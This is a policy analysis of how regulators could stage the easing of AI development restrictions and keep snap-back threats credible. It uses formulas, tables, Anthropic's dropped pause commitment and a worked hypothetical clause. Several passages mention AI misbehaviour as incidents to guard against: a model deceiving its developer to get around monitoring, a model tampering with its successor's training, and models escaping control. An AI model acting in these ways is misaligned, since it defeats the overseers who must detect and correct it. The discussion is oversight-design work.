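If compute keeps growing during a restriction, a longer restriction could lead to a much faster intelligence explosion when it collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* critiques Plan A, a proposed international slowdown that holds back software from about 2030 but lets compute grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. At the same conversion rate from compute to speed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A company or country that cheated could also adopt every algorithm the deal had banned, all at once. Nobody has evidence that the conversion rate holds over a 10,000-fold increase, so the 2040 figure is little more than an illustration, but it is hard to dispute that more compute would make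 the explosion faster.

How much harm the stored compute could do depends on what would have happened otherwise. Forethought accepts that for someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects compute shortages to prevent such an explosion, the stored compute could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

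AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later. Somebody must suddenly reverse or evade the limit, and progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been. Staged relaxation is meant to avoid the first condition. In the example, the regulator could raise the research share from 5% to 10% and then to 20%, so that no step more than doubled it.

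A company probably never catches up completely after a restriction ends, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and it can't run them all at once. After a short restriction, though, it can come close. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the company will recover more than nine-tenths of the lost time.

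The AI Futures Project proposes different remedies for different types of stored progress. Its proposed ban on buying AI-generated data would not cover data that a company generated itself before the restriction began. A regulator could require companies to declare such data and get approval before training on it, but a company could mix it with other material, and auditors would have to trace the origin of each dataset. The rule would also delay safety researchers' access to some data they need.

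For international agreements, the group suggests altering data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

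Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a cheater's data centres would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the cheater could have copied its new models elsewhere. The cheater might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or prepared to defend its buildings. The largest doubt is whether a country would carry out the threat, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

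The group thinks this remedy matters less for restrictions within one country, which it expects to gain a year or so of time at most. A government with authority over its own companies could more simply use Westover's fixed limit, which does not rise as a company adds chips.

None of these remedies deals with efficiency gains made by people, and banning them would be unwise because they also make AI cheaper for customers. Auditors could instead measure how much work a standard amount of compute does at the start and end of a pause. If that amount doubles, a first step to 2.5% would have roughly the effect that 5% would have had before the pause. The correction would be rough, since a more efficient way to run a model doesn't always make training more efficient.

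### Making a step easier to reverse

Regulators can also choose steps that are easier to reverse, most obviously by first easing limits on activities they can quickly cut back again. For example, they could let companies use a larger share of their compute for research before letting them build more data centres, since a company can move chips back to customers within days. Forethought similarly recommends slowly improving software while holding hardware constant. If that goes badly, governments can add compute later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres.

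This keeps the choice of strategy open, but it doesn't make the software progress reversible. A government could in principle demolish a data centre, but it has no equivalent way to remove an algorithm, and Forethought concedes that software is likelier than hardware to leak to secret projects. Its recommendation also has a safety drawback, because more compute would let companies run large models whose reasoning people can read, while better software might produce smaller models that reason in ways people can't follow. It makes sense for a government easing limits on its own companies to raise the research share first and decide separately on growth in total compute. A company could evade the limit by renting undeclared chips, so the disclosure system would have to cover rented compute too.

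Freezing the list of models that may do AI research during probation would keep the evidence consistent and make a step easier to reverse. The company could not use a new model to build the next one, so its progress would not compound. But it could evade the freeze fairly easily by training an approved older model on the new one's answers, or its engineers could use a rival's latest model. The freeze would have to cover both, and auditors would need to check which models staff actually use.

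Gould and Bostock's estimates of small delays from waiting periods suggest that the freeze would do little to hurt the company or protect the public over a short probation. Over a year, the gap between the old and new models would be much wider, and safety researchers would also go without the better model unless the rule exempted them.

Custody of model weights has a precedent in the Iran deal, under which excess centrifuges went into storage monitored by inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). When Iran later abandoned its limit on centrifuge numbers, the Center called the step "entirely reversible" because Iran could uninstall the machines and seal them up. Iran would still keep the experience it had gained from running them.

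If restrictions were reimposed, a company could encrypt a model's weights and split the key with the regulator, so that neither could use the model alone. This is better than deletion because investigators could still study a model that had misbehaved. But a hidden copy of the weights would be harder for inspectors to find than uranium centrifuges, because it looks like any other data. Storing the most capable models together would also attract thieves.

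The company could also retrain the model from scratch, so custody works best alongside a compute limit. If a training run took two months with 30% of the company's compute, repeating it with 5% would take a year. Better methods would shorten that, but the regulator would probably still gain several months.

Iran's case also shows the value of keeping records. From February 2021 Iran withheld monitoring data from inspectors and promised to hand over the recordings if the nuclear deal was restored. The Arms Control Association warned that missing data could leave permanent gaps in what inspectors knew. An AI company should have to log every research job while looser restrictions are in force, and give an outside body a sealed copy that the company can't edit. Without those records, auditors could not tell which models, datasets and discoveries came from the period after a problem began. Storage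 would be cheap, but the logs would contain trade secrets, and companies would worry about who might open them.

Smaller steps reduce *s* in the formula. If a step raised research speed to only 1.4 times ordinary instead of three, the same 90-day delay would leave the company with 126 days of progress instead of 270. But smaller steps take longer overall. Going from 5% of compute to 60% by doubling the share each time takes four steps, or 48 weeks with a twelve-week probation after each. Raising the share by a quarter of its current level each time takes twelve steps and nearly three years, and the first few increases would be smaller than the likely error in the company's figures.

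Regulators can reduce *n*, the time from detection to the return of the restriction, by practising. Before the first relaxation, and once during each probation, a regulator could order a company back to the previous rung for a week and time the change. The company would lose several days of extra research. But the drill would reveal obstacles before a real reimposition, such as experiments that staff can't stop safely or chips that take days to reassign to customers.

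## Whether the threat to reimpose stays believable once a firm has recovered

A regulator that has practised can reimpose a restriction within days, but it may not want to if the company has by then signed large contracts and become hard to do without. If the company can predict this, the threat won't restrain it.

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan to announce today may not be the best one to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with houses on a flood plain. A government that would prefer nobody built there announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them costs less than letting them flood, so the government builds the dams, as the builders expected. The government's goals never changed, but the houses made its announced policy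 more expensive to keep.

### How long the threat lasts

Let *H* be the harm that a regulator expects to avoid by reimposing a restriction. Reimposing it has a fixed cost *C*, such as legal disputes and interrupted experiments. It also has a cost that grows with *momentum*, which is everything a company regains after a relaxation: research speed, revenue, customers, staff and political weight. If each month since the relaxation adds *k*, this part of the cost is *km* after *m* months. Under an automatic clause, officials who want to stop the reimposition also have to pay a cost *O*, perhaps by publishing a decision to ignore their own rule and defending it in Congress. The regulator reimposes only if

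*H* + *O* > *C* + *km*.

The threat is therefore believable for (*H* + *O* − *C*) / *k* months. The units are arbitrary, and the table starts from *H* = 10, *C* = 2 and *k* = 1.

| Case | Months without an automatic clause | Months with one (*O* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 8 | 13 |
| Company grows twice as fast (*k* = 2) | 4 | 6.5 |
| Only a 50% chance that the problem is real (*H* = 5) | 3 | 8 |
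| Harm avoided grows by 0.5 a month | 16 | 26 |

An automatic snap-back clause keeps the threat to reimpose restrictions believable for longer, but not indefinitely. It adds *O*/*k* months, which is less time when the company is growing quickly.

The company can outlast the threat by growing quickly, especially by making commitments that other people depend on, such as long contracts for data centres. It can also outlast the threat by keeping quiet about problems. Suppose it discovers in month two that a model has tampered with its successor's training. If it reports this, the regulator weighs a benefit of 10 from reimposing the limit against a harm of 4, and reimposes it. If the problem comes out in month nine, the harm has risen to 11 and the regulator does not reimpose the limit. A company that grew twice as fast and left the regulator only half convinced could outlast the threat in six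 weeks, or in four months under an automatic clause.

The last row of the table gives the best reason to doubt this result. More capable models can do more damage, so the harm avoided by reimposing restrictions may grow along with the cost of acting. If that harm grew by one unit a month or more, the threat to reimpose would never fade. But a late reimposition can't undo the progress a firm has retained, which reduces the benefit of acting. Officials also respond only to harm they believe in, so a warning that half of them doubt may have little effect even if the danger has doubled.

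### What makes a large AI company costly to restrict

In practice, a firm's momentum may build much faster than linearly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The quarterly rise equals growth of about 14% a month, even after a slowdown.

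A limit on research would not stop this revenue immediately, since the company could still sell its existing models. It might even improve the company's finances at first. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter and mainly blamed compute bought on expensive short-term terms. Chips moved from research to serving customers could replace some of that compute. Revenue would suffer later, when rivals released better models.

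That later damage worries people who have lent to the company or built for it. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The plan makes sense only if revenue keeps rising, so a long restriction would alarm chip suppliers, construction firms and the towns where the data centres are. A short restriction would be easier to withstand, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover more than two years of operating expenses with no revenue. A regulator could reasonably disbelieve a company in that position if it said that twelve weeks at a stricter limit would ruin it.

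Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors can now price in a reimposed restriction the same day. But they have little power to make the managers resist it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the business can choose most of the directors. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than two weeks after the listing (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That step was small and voluntary, but it suggests that a listing doesn't rule out restraint.

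A restriction can hurt the government when its own agencies are customers of the restricted company. In June, security executives argued that the order against Anthropic could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Federal agencies were among the first institutions to get Mythos 5 back. But a government that has already stopped buying from a company loses less by restricting it. In February, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

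The effect on competition depends on how many companies the regulator restricts. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a company restricted alone for twelve weeks could lose its place, and officials would seem to be picking winners. The national lead over China would hardly change, because the other American companies would carry on.

If the regulator restricted all American companies, the domestic race would stay roughly even, but China could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. A six-month pause would use about half of that year. Unless American companies rebuilt their lead afterward, China would be more likely to catch up during a second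 pause than during the first.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest example in AI of a threat that lapsed is one that a company made against itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

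On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that had no such commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
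- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the thresholds were not prompting governments to act as Anthropic had hoped.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the model's terms, ambiguity lowered *H*, while competition and the difficulty of the safeguards raised the cost of pausing. Nolan's figures also imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.8 billion in the quarter when it dropped the promise, more than three times the figure two quarters earlier. The company did not give growth as a reason, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it was one.

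Anthropic had always been able to override the promise fairly easily. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an escape clause that at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The company could also rewrite the whole policy, as it did in February, and it lists three more versions by 26 May. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

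The February version also removed a threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a written case that its risks were acceptable once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. The new version kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR's October estimate was too imprecise to settle whether a model had met a threshold like that, so even the remaining one would have been hard to apply.

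Anthropic kept the commitments it could practically meet. Its safeguards against helping people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons had been in force since May 2025, and it wrote that they had come at reasonable cost. It also credited the old policy with pushing it to develop them. The policy therefore changed what the company did, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to pause.

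The case is less informative about regulators, because Anthropic was judging itself and stood to lose market share. Still, a regulator will hear the same argument about competitors from every company it restricts. Anthropic also delayed its next training run in November without a binding promise to do so, so dropping the commitment did not end its willingness to wait. Williams and Freund think admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have kept.

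Anthropic did lose some trust over the change. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The risk of such damage to its reputation gives a company a reason not to override a rule, but here it was not enough to prevent the override.

### Two readings of the June order

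Commerce lifted its order against Anthropic after 18 days, amid protests from security executives and questions from Congress. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, criticised the order because every model has vulnerabilities that need fixing, and asked whether the government now had a "kill-switch" to use whenever someone reported a vulnerability. It looks as if Commerce gave in as the pressure grew, but it also obtained a new classifier and three commitments, so it may have stopped because it had most of what it wanted.

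The order may instead have made later threats more believable, because the government had shown that it would cut off a leading company over one report. OpenAI apparently drew that lesson when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6's launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "Bad news". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the episode as evidence that Anthropic had not been singled out. Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, but the government had already taken this kind of action.

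The order shows that officials were willing to act, as the contrary reading holds. It is weaker evidence that they would act once a company had recovered, because it came three days after Fable 5's release, when few customers could have built much around the model. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Still, the company's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter, so the order did no obvious lasting damage to its business. Officials could fairly cite that figure in response to dire predictions about the next restriction, although growth had been much faster in the quarter before.

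Companies believed the government might act again, but they didn't know what would provoke it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. A company facing that kind of threat has more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to make its models safer. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could restrict one company and spare a competitor in which his family had invested. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which may have made it politically easier to restrict than a company the administration liked.

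The legal doubts Reddie raised about the June order can also discourage officials from issuing a second one. If a company challenged it in court and won, the government could no longer credibly threaten any company, so officials might prefer to keep threatening rather than risk a ruling.

### Remedies

Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the inequality. The table again starts from *H* = 10, *C* = 2 and *k* = 1 with no automatic clause, in which case the threat stays believable for eight months. Nobody has measured these effects, so the assumed values allow only a rough comparison.

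| Remedy | Assumed effect | Months the threat lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Relief lapses unless renewed | Momentum builds more slowly (*k* = 0.8) | 10 |
| An outside body holds a trigger | It gives the costs a quarter of their weight | 38 |
| Company moves back one rung only | 60% of the benefit for 30% of the cost | 18 |
| Bond pays the people whom reimposition hurts | Cost falls by 3 | 11 |
| Company signs the terms in advance | No fixed cost (*C* = 0) | 10 |
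| Regulator protects its reputation | Benefit rises by 3 | 11 |

Relief that lapses unless renewed helps less than it seems to, because officials who would not reimpose a limit will probably renew the relief for the same reasons. Congress created the US research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2015. An expiry date did push the European governments to act over Iran, but by then they had an unusually clear record of breaches.

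The renewal date probably has more effect before it arrives, because it discourages long-term commitments, as the Iran snapback may have done. A renewal rule is also stronger if officials can extend the relief only after a positive finding, such as a completed test, and not merely because nobody has proved a problem.

Giving several bodies the power to trigger a snap-back works if they decide independently. If each of three independent bodies had a 40% chance of acting on a real problem, the chance that at least one acted would be 78%. If all three heard the same lobbyists and read the same data, the chance might be little better than 40%. Extra triggers also mean more mistakes. If each of the three independent bodies had a 5% chance of acting wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 14%.

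It is probably more useful to leave the decision to reimpose restrictions to one body that doesn't answer for the economic harm. Many governments did something similar in response to time inconsistency in monetary policy, letting independent central banks set interest rates. An outside auditor of AI companies would not have to explain lost jobs or a falling share price to voters, so it might care too little about them. A government that disliked the auditor's decisions could also replace it.

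The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An override would suit a snap-back, because the restriction would hold until Congress voted to lift it. Court review is needed to protect against abuse, but it could weaken the threat if judges routinely suspended restrictions during a case. Instead of allowing such suspensions, the law could require a ruling within weeks.

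Threatening a smaller reimposition is more believable only if it reduces the cost by more than it reduces the benefit. If moving a company back one rung avoided half the harm at half the cost, the threat would be no more believable. For AI research the cost probably does fall faster. A company whose research share drops from 20% of compute to 10% keeps its products, its staff and many of its experiments, but the formula in Tadepalli's analysis implies that its progress would still slow by about a quarter if research labour were unchanged. If a model has broken out of its developer's control, however, moving back one rung is too weak a response, and the regulator would have to impose the strictest rung and bear the full cost.

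Under a bond scheme, a company deposits money before the regulator relaxes a restriction and loses it if the regulator reimposes the restriction. The bond would have to be large, since Anthropic took in $1 billion every five or six days last quarter. A bond worth a month of its revenue would be about $5.7 billion, or 4% of the money it has available, so it could afford one. Forfeited bonds should go to customers and others whom the restriction hurts, which would make the restriction easier to reimpose. If they went to the regulator, officials would have a reason to find violations.

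The bond should also be cash held by a third party. American states require coal companies to guarantee that they will restore mined land, but some states accepted the companies' own promises, and several large producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Company shares would be a poor substitute because their price would fall just when the regulator needed them.

A bond's main weakness is that it gives the company another reason to hide incidents and dispute readings. Officials who hesitate to reimpose a limit may hesitate more if doing so would cost the company billions. One solution is for the company to forfeit the bond when the outside body confirms a breach, even if officials then decide against reimposing the limit.

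A company could also sign the reimposed terms before it receives any relief, agreeing to the stricter limit, the data it must supply and a quick way to settle disputes, much as Wells Fargo waived its right to challenge the Federal Reserve's order. This removes most of the legal delay, but in the model it adds only two months, because momentum makes up most of the cost. The terms would do more if they also required the company to put a break clause in its contracts with data centre owners and large customers. Those partners would then plan for a return to the stricter limit and have less reason to fight it.

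Signed terms bind the company more firmly than the government. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift, and new officials could decline to enforce an agreement their predecessors made. The AI Futures Project expects domestic rules on AI development to last only a limited time anyway. Terms written into a law would last longer than an agreement with one agency.

A regulator that deals with the same companies repeatedly has a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so is against its short-term interest, because backing down makes its later threats less believable. This works best when the regulator's reputation will matter for a long time, as a central bank's does. But the critical period for AI may be short. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, it lasts eighteen months at full speed.

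Suppose that a regulator needs the threat to reimpose restrictions in months six, twelve and eighteen. Each time, reimposing them has a direct benefit of 10 units and disadvantages worth 14, and keeping each later threat believable is worth another 3. In month six the regulator has two later threats to protect, so the total benefit is 16 and it acts. In month twelve it has one, so the benefit is 13 and it backs down. In month eighteen it has none, so the benefit is 10 and it backs down again. Reputation therefore gives the regulator the least reason to act when the models are most capable. Companies that foresee the end of the period may also test the regulator earlier, although in practice nobody knows when it will end.

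A regulator can build its reputation while reimposing restrictions still causes little disruption. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing development early sets a precedent and gives institutions practice. The same applies to snap-back clauses, so moving a company back one stage for a modest breach in the first months could make the threat of a later, more disruptive reimposition more believable.

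Companies may also restrain one another through repeated dealings. The AI Futures Project suggests that if all of them trusted the same risk assessments, each could slow down a little as the others did. It calls this arrangement very fragile because one company could restart the race by breaking away.

### When the clause is too strict

Making the clause almost impossible to override, so that the threat stays believable, may lead a regulator never to relax the restriction at all, because it could not stop a mistaken reimposition. Suppose that easing a limit for one probation period brings a benefit of four units and a needless reimposition does ten units of harm. Under the earlier example of a rule that acts on one bad reading, a false alarm occurs in 47% of periods. The expected harm is 4.7 units, which exceeds the benefit, so a cautious regulator would keep the limit. If the rule required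 two bad readings in a row, the expected harm would be below 0.5 and the regulator would ease the limit.

A strict clause can also fail after the relaxation, because officials may avoid recording the reading that would trigger it. Suppose a doubtful reading arrives in month ten, with a 30% chance that the problem is real. Reimposing the limit would mean a loss of 12 for an expected benefit of 3, so a well-meaning official would want to avoid it. Overriding the clause openly would mean a loss of 5, but deciding that the test was faulty, or ordering another one and waiting, may mean almost no loss. Under an automatic clause, the argument then shifts from whether to reimpose the limit to whether the reading counts, which is much harder for the public to follow.

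Anthropic described a similar problem with its old policy. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a capability threshold crossed could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Anthropic says that it applied the safeguards in unclear cases, which counts in its favour. But the safeguards were affordable at the time, so those choices are weak evidence of what it would have done if it had faced a long pause.

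The economist Susanne Lohmann studied a version of this trade-off in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). She found that a government does best with an independent central banker whom it can overrule only by accepting some penalty. If overruling carries no penalty, the commitment does not bind the government, and if overruling is impossible, the government cannot respond to an emergency. A snap-back clause could work similarly by letting officials suspend a reimposition only in public, with written reasons, and for a few weeks at a time. With that option, they would have less need to dispute the reading that triggered the reimposition.

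A single override cost won't suit every reading. In the model, keeping the threat believable for twelve months against a confirmed problem takes an override cost of just over 4. The same cost would force officials to reimpose the limit for up to seven months on a reading with only an even chance of being right. The clause could therefore set a high override cost after a confirmed serious incident and a low one after a doubtful statistic. Someone other than the officials who bear the cost should decide which case applies.

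## A sample clause worked through three situations

The clause below is hypothetical, and no government or company has adopted it. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple. It governs one company, which starts at the strictest of four levels of restriction.

| Rung | Compute that must serve outside customers | Models the company may use for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All of it | None |
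| 3 | At least 90% | Those that finished training at least nine months ago |
| 2 | At least 70% | Those that finished at least three months ago |
| 1 | No minimum | Those that finished at least 14 days ago; the company reports its compute use and incidents |

1. The regulator may move the company to a lighter rung, one rung at a time.
2. Each move to a lighter rung starts a probation period of 90 days. An outside auditor takes a reading every 14 days. If the last reading is bad, the period continues until the next one.
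3. After two bad readings in a row, or one severe incident, the company returns to the next stricter rung within three days. No official has to approve the return.
4. A return starts a new 90-day period on the stricter rung. After a second return, the next period lasts 180 days.
5. Permission to stay on a lighter rung lapses at the end of the period unless the regulator renews it or moves the company on. If the regulator is late and the last reading was good, permission continues for 21 days. Once the company completes probation on rung 1, the regulator must renew permission every year, and the rule on severe incidents still applies.
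6. The company may appeal within 48 hours of the notice of return, and the regulator must decide within five days. The return stays in force meanwhile. If the company wins, it goes back to its rung and resumes the period where it stopped.
7. A model trained largely on the outputs or weights of a barred model is also barred.

A reading is bad if the company has exceeded its compute limit, or if its research over the fortnight ran at more than 1.5 times the pace before AI began to accelerate the work. The definition of a severe incident is based on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. This definition covers theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring. Item 7, from the same bill, closes the loophole of training an approved older model on a new one's answers.

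### A company with good readings

The regulator moves the company to rung 3 on 1 March 2027. The auditor takes readings every second Monday from 15 March to 24 May, and all six are good. The company moves to rung 2 on 30 May and to rung 1 on 28 August. Its third period ends on 26 November, 270 days after it left the full pause.

Even a company that does nothing wrong could miss these dates by chance. If each reading has a 10% chance of looking bad when nothing is wrong, the company has about a 15% chance of at least one false return over the three periods. A company that has a severe incident every six months on average still has a 23% chance of completing all three periods without one, so item 5 keeps the incident rule in force afterwards.

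The steps are large. On 30 May the compute not reserved for customers triples, from 10% to 30%. That alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast, by the formula in Tadepalli's analysis. The newest permitted model also becomes six months newer that day, and at METR's November pace the length of task a model can do roughly triples in six months. A real clause would probably need a rung between 3 and 2, which would add another 90 days.

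### A measurement error

Suppose that the company reaches rung 2 on 30 May as before, but a logging fault counts some customers' jobs as research. The readings on 27 June and 11 July are bad, and the company is back on rung 3 by 14 July.

If errors are independent, the chance of a false return in one period is 5.4%. This is slightly higher than the 4.6% for six readings because item 2 adds a seventh reading when the sixth is bad. But a logging fault tends to last until somebody finds it. If half of all false readings repeat a fortnight later, the chance rises to about 17%.

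Without an appeal, a software bug would keep the company on rung 3 until 12 October and on rung 2 until 10 January 2028, delaying its move to rung 1 by 135 days. With the appeal, it receives notice on 11 July, files by 13 July and has a decision by 18 July. It spends four days on rung 3 and reaches rung 1 on 1 September.

The time limits for the appeal come from another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which also keeps an order in force during the appeal. Under that bill, an appeal fails if the government doesn't answer in time, which is sensible after a severe incident. For a disputed measurement, a drafter could reverse the rule so that the company wins if the regulator misses the deadline. The FRONTIER Act is slower, allowing ten days to request a hearing and 30 more to decide, but it requires the government to prove its case. Five days is too short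 for a company to prove much. The auditor should use the time to repeat the measurement by a different method, in this case by checking a sample of jobs against customers' bills.

### Research that triples in speed

In the third situation, the company again moves to rung 2 on 30 May. On 9 June, day 10, a strong model that finished training on 9 March passes the three-month limit and starts doing research. Research then runs at three times ordinary speed.

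The reading on 13 June, day 14, averages ten days at ordinary speed and four at triple speed, which gives 1.57 times ordinary speed, just over the limit. The reading on 27 June is the full three times ordinary speed, and the company returns to rung 3 on 30 June, day 31. By then it has done 21 days of research at triple speed, and it keeps that progress, which would have taken about 63 days at ordinary speed.

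Small changes to the assumptions make this much worse. If the limit were twice ordinary speed, the first reading would look fine and the company would return on day 45 with 105 days' worth of progress. If each reading had only an 80% chance of catching the problem, the company would return on about day 42 on average, with about 97 days' worth of progress. The bigger problem is that nobody can yet measure research speed this precisely every fortnight, as METR's wide estimate for Anthropic suggests. A real clause would have to use a rougher substitute, such as how much more the company's AI agents get done on a fixed set of research tasks.

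On 30 June the company is 42 days ahead of where ordinary research would have put it. If rung 3 holds it to half of ordinary speed, it will lose that lead by 22 September, six days before its new period ends. If rung 3 slows it only to 80%, the lead will last 210 days. The company may not have broken any rule, since the model was old enough to use. It will say that the regulator is punishing success, and it will probably appeal, arguing that the reading is wrong, as the innocent company did.

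### Changing one term at a time

Each row of the table changes one term of the clause. The second column assumes that errors are independent. The third uses the faulty readings of 27 June and 11 July (or only the first, where one is enough) and assumes that no appeal corrects them. The last column is for the company whose research tripled in speed. The figures for the discretionary version assume that officials take 30 days to decide and spot half of all false alarms in that time.

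| Version | Chance of a false return per period | Delay from a false return | Progress retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause as written | 5.4% | 135 days | 63 days |
| 45-day periods | 2.8% | 90 days | 63 days |
| 180-day periods | 10.5% | 225 days | 63 days |
| One bad reading is enough | 47% | 121 days | 21 days |
| Officials decide on each return | 2.7% | 165 days | 153 days |
| Return to rung 4 | 5.4% | 225 days | 63 days |

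Shorter probation periods bring fewer false returns and a shorter delay after each one, and they don't change what the fast company keeps. But they leave less time for severe incidents to appear. For a company that has one every six months on average, the chance of seeing at least one drops from 39% in 90 days to 22% in 45. Longer periods delay good companies, and 180-day periods would double their wait for rung 1 from 180 days to 360.

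**One reading or two.** Acting on one bad reading cuts retained progress by two-thirds, but innocent companies lose far more time. They lose an average of 57 days per period (the chance of a false return multiplied by the delay), compared with 7 under the two-reading rule. If appeals corrected four false returns in five within four days, these averages would fall to about 13 days and 2 days. A regulator that trusted its appeal process could then consider acting on one reading, although it would have to hear an appeal in almost half of all periods in which nothing was wrong.

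**Automatic or discretionary return.** Leaving the decision to officials halves false returns but more than doubles what the fast company keeps. Officials may well hesitate, and if they put off the decision until permission lapsed on day 90, the company would keep 240 days' worth. In the earlier example of a threat that fades as a company recovers, a discretionary threat lasted eight months, and this company is on rung 1 probation from month six to month nine.

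Returning the company all the way to rung 4, rather than moving it back one rung, erases the 42-day lead in about six weeks instead of twelve, but it does not undo progress already made. It also does much more harm if the return is a mistake, and it stops the company's safety research, because every chip has to serve customers. A separate emergency power would handle a model that has escaped its developer's control better than a harsher penalty for every bad reading.

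### Who would need which legal power

No American agency could impose this clause today without a company's consent. The table gives the position for each part.

| Part of the clause | Who would need the power | Existing legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on compute and incidents | Commerce or a new agency | Some precedent under the Defense Production Act |
| Auditors inside the company | Commerce or a new agency | None without consent |
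| Floor on compute for customers | Commerce or a new agency | None |
| Model-age rule | Commerce or a new agency | None, except perhaps for foreign staff |
| Return that no official has to approve | Commerce or a new agency, under a law that says so | None |
| Permission that lapses unless renewed | Commerce or a new agency, under a law that says so | None, and general law leans the other way |
| Appeal within days | The same agency | It could write its own rule once it had the other powers |

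The executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier AI disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the Center for American Progress points out. An essay in Just Security adds that the order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement, and predicts that courts would quickly stop a permit system without statutory backing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework that followed was still unpublished in October.

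Export controls let Commerce act within hours in June, but they cover only exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the best fit for these powers. A control on weights would mainly affect a company's foreign employees, who may include the people needed to fix the problem. An American engineer who uses a model in a Californian data centre to design its successor exports nothing. The House thought that even controlling remote access by foreigners required new legislation, and passed a bill in January.

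The "is informed" letter is the closest existing tool to a three-day return, because Commerce can send one without the public consultation that a regulation requires. Commerce has normally used these letters to stop sales to particular buyers, such as Chinese firms possibly involved in weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Commerce also relied on a power over emerging technologies, and Rep. Liccardo and three colleagues asked whether it had skipped the consultation with other departments and the public that the law requires when it uses that power.

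Other emergency laws are no better suited. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. There is precedent for a reporting duty, since the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers share safety test results. But according to AEI, a Washington think tank, no clear provision of that act lets a president stop domestic AI development.

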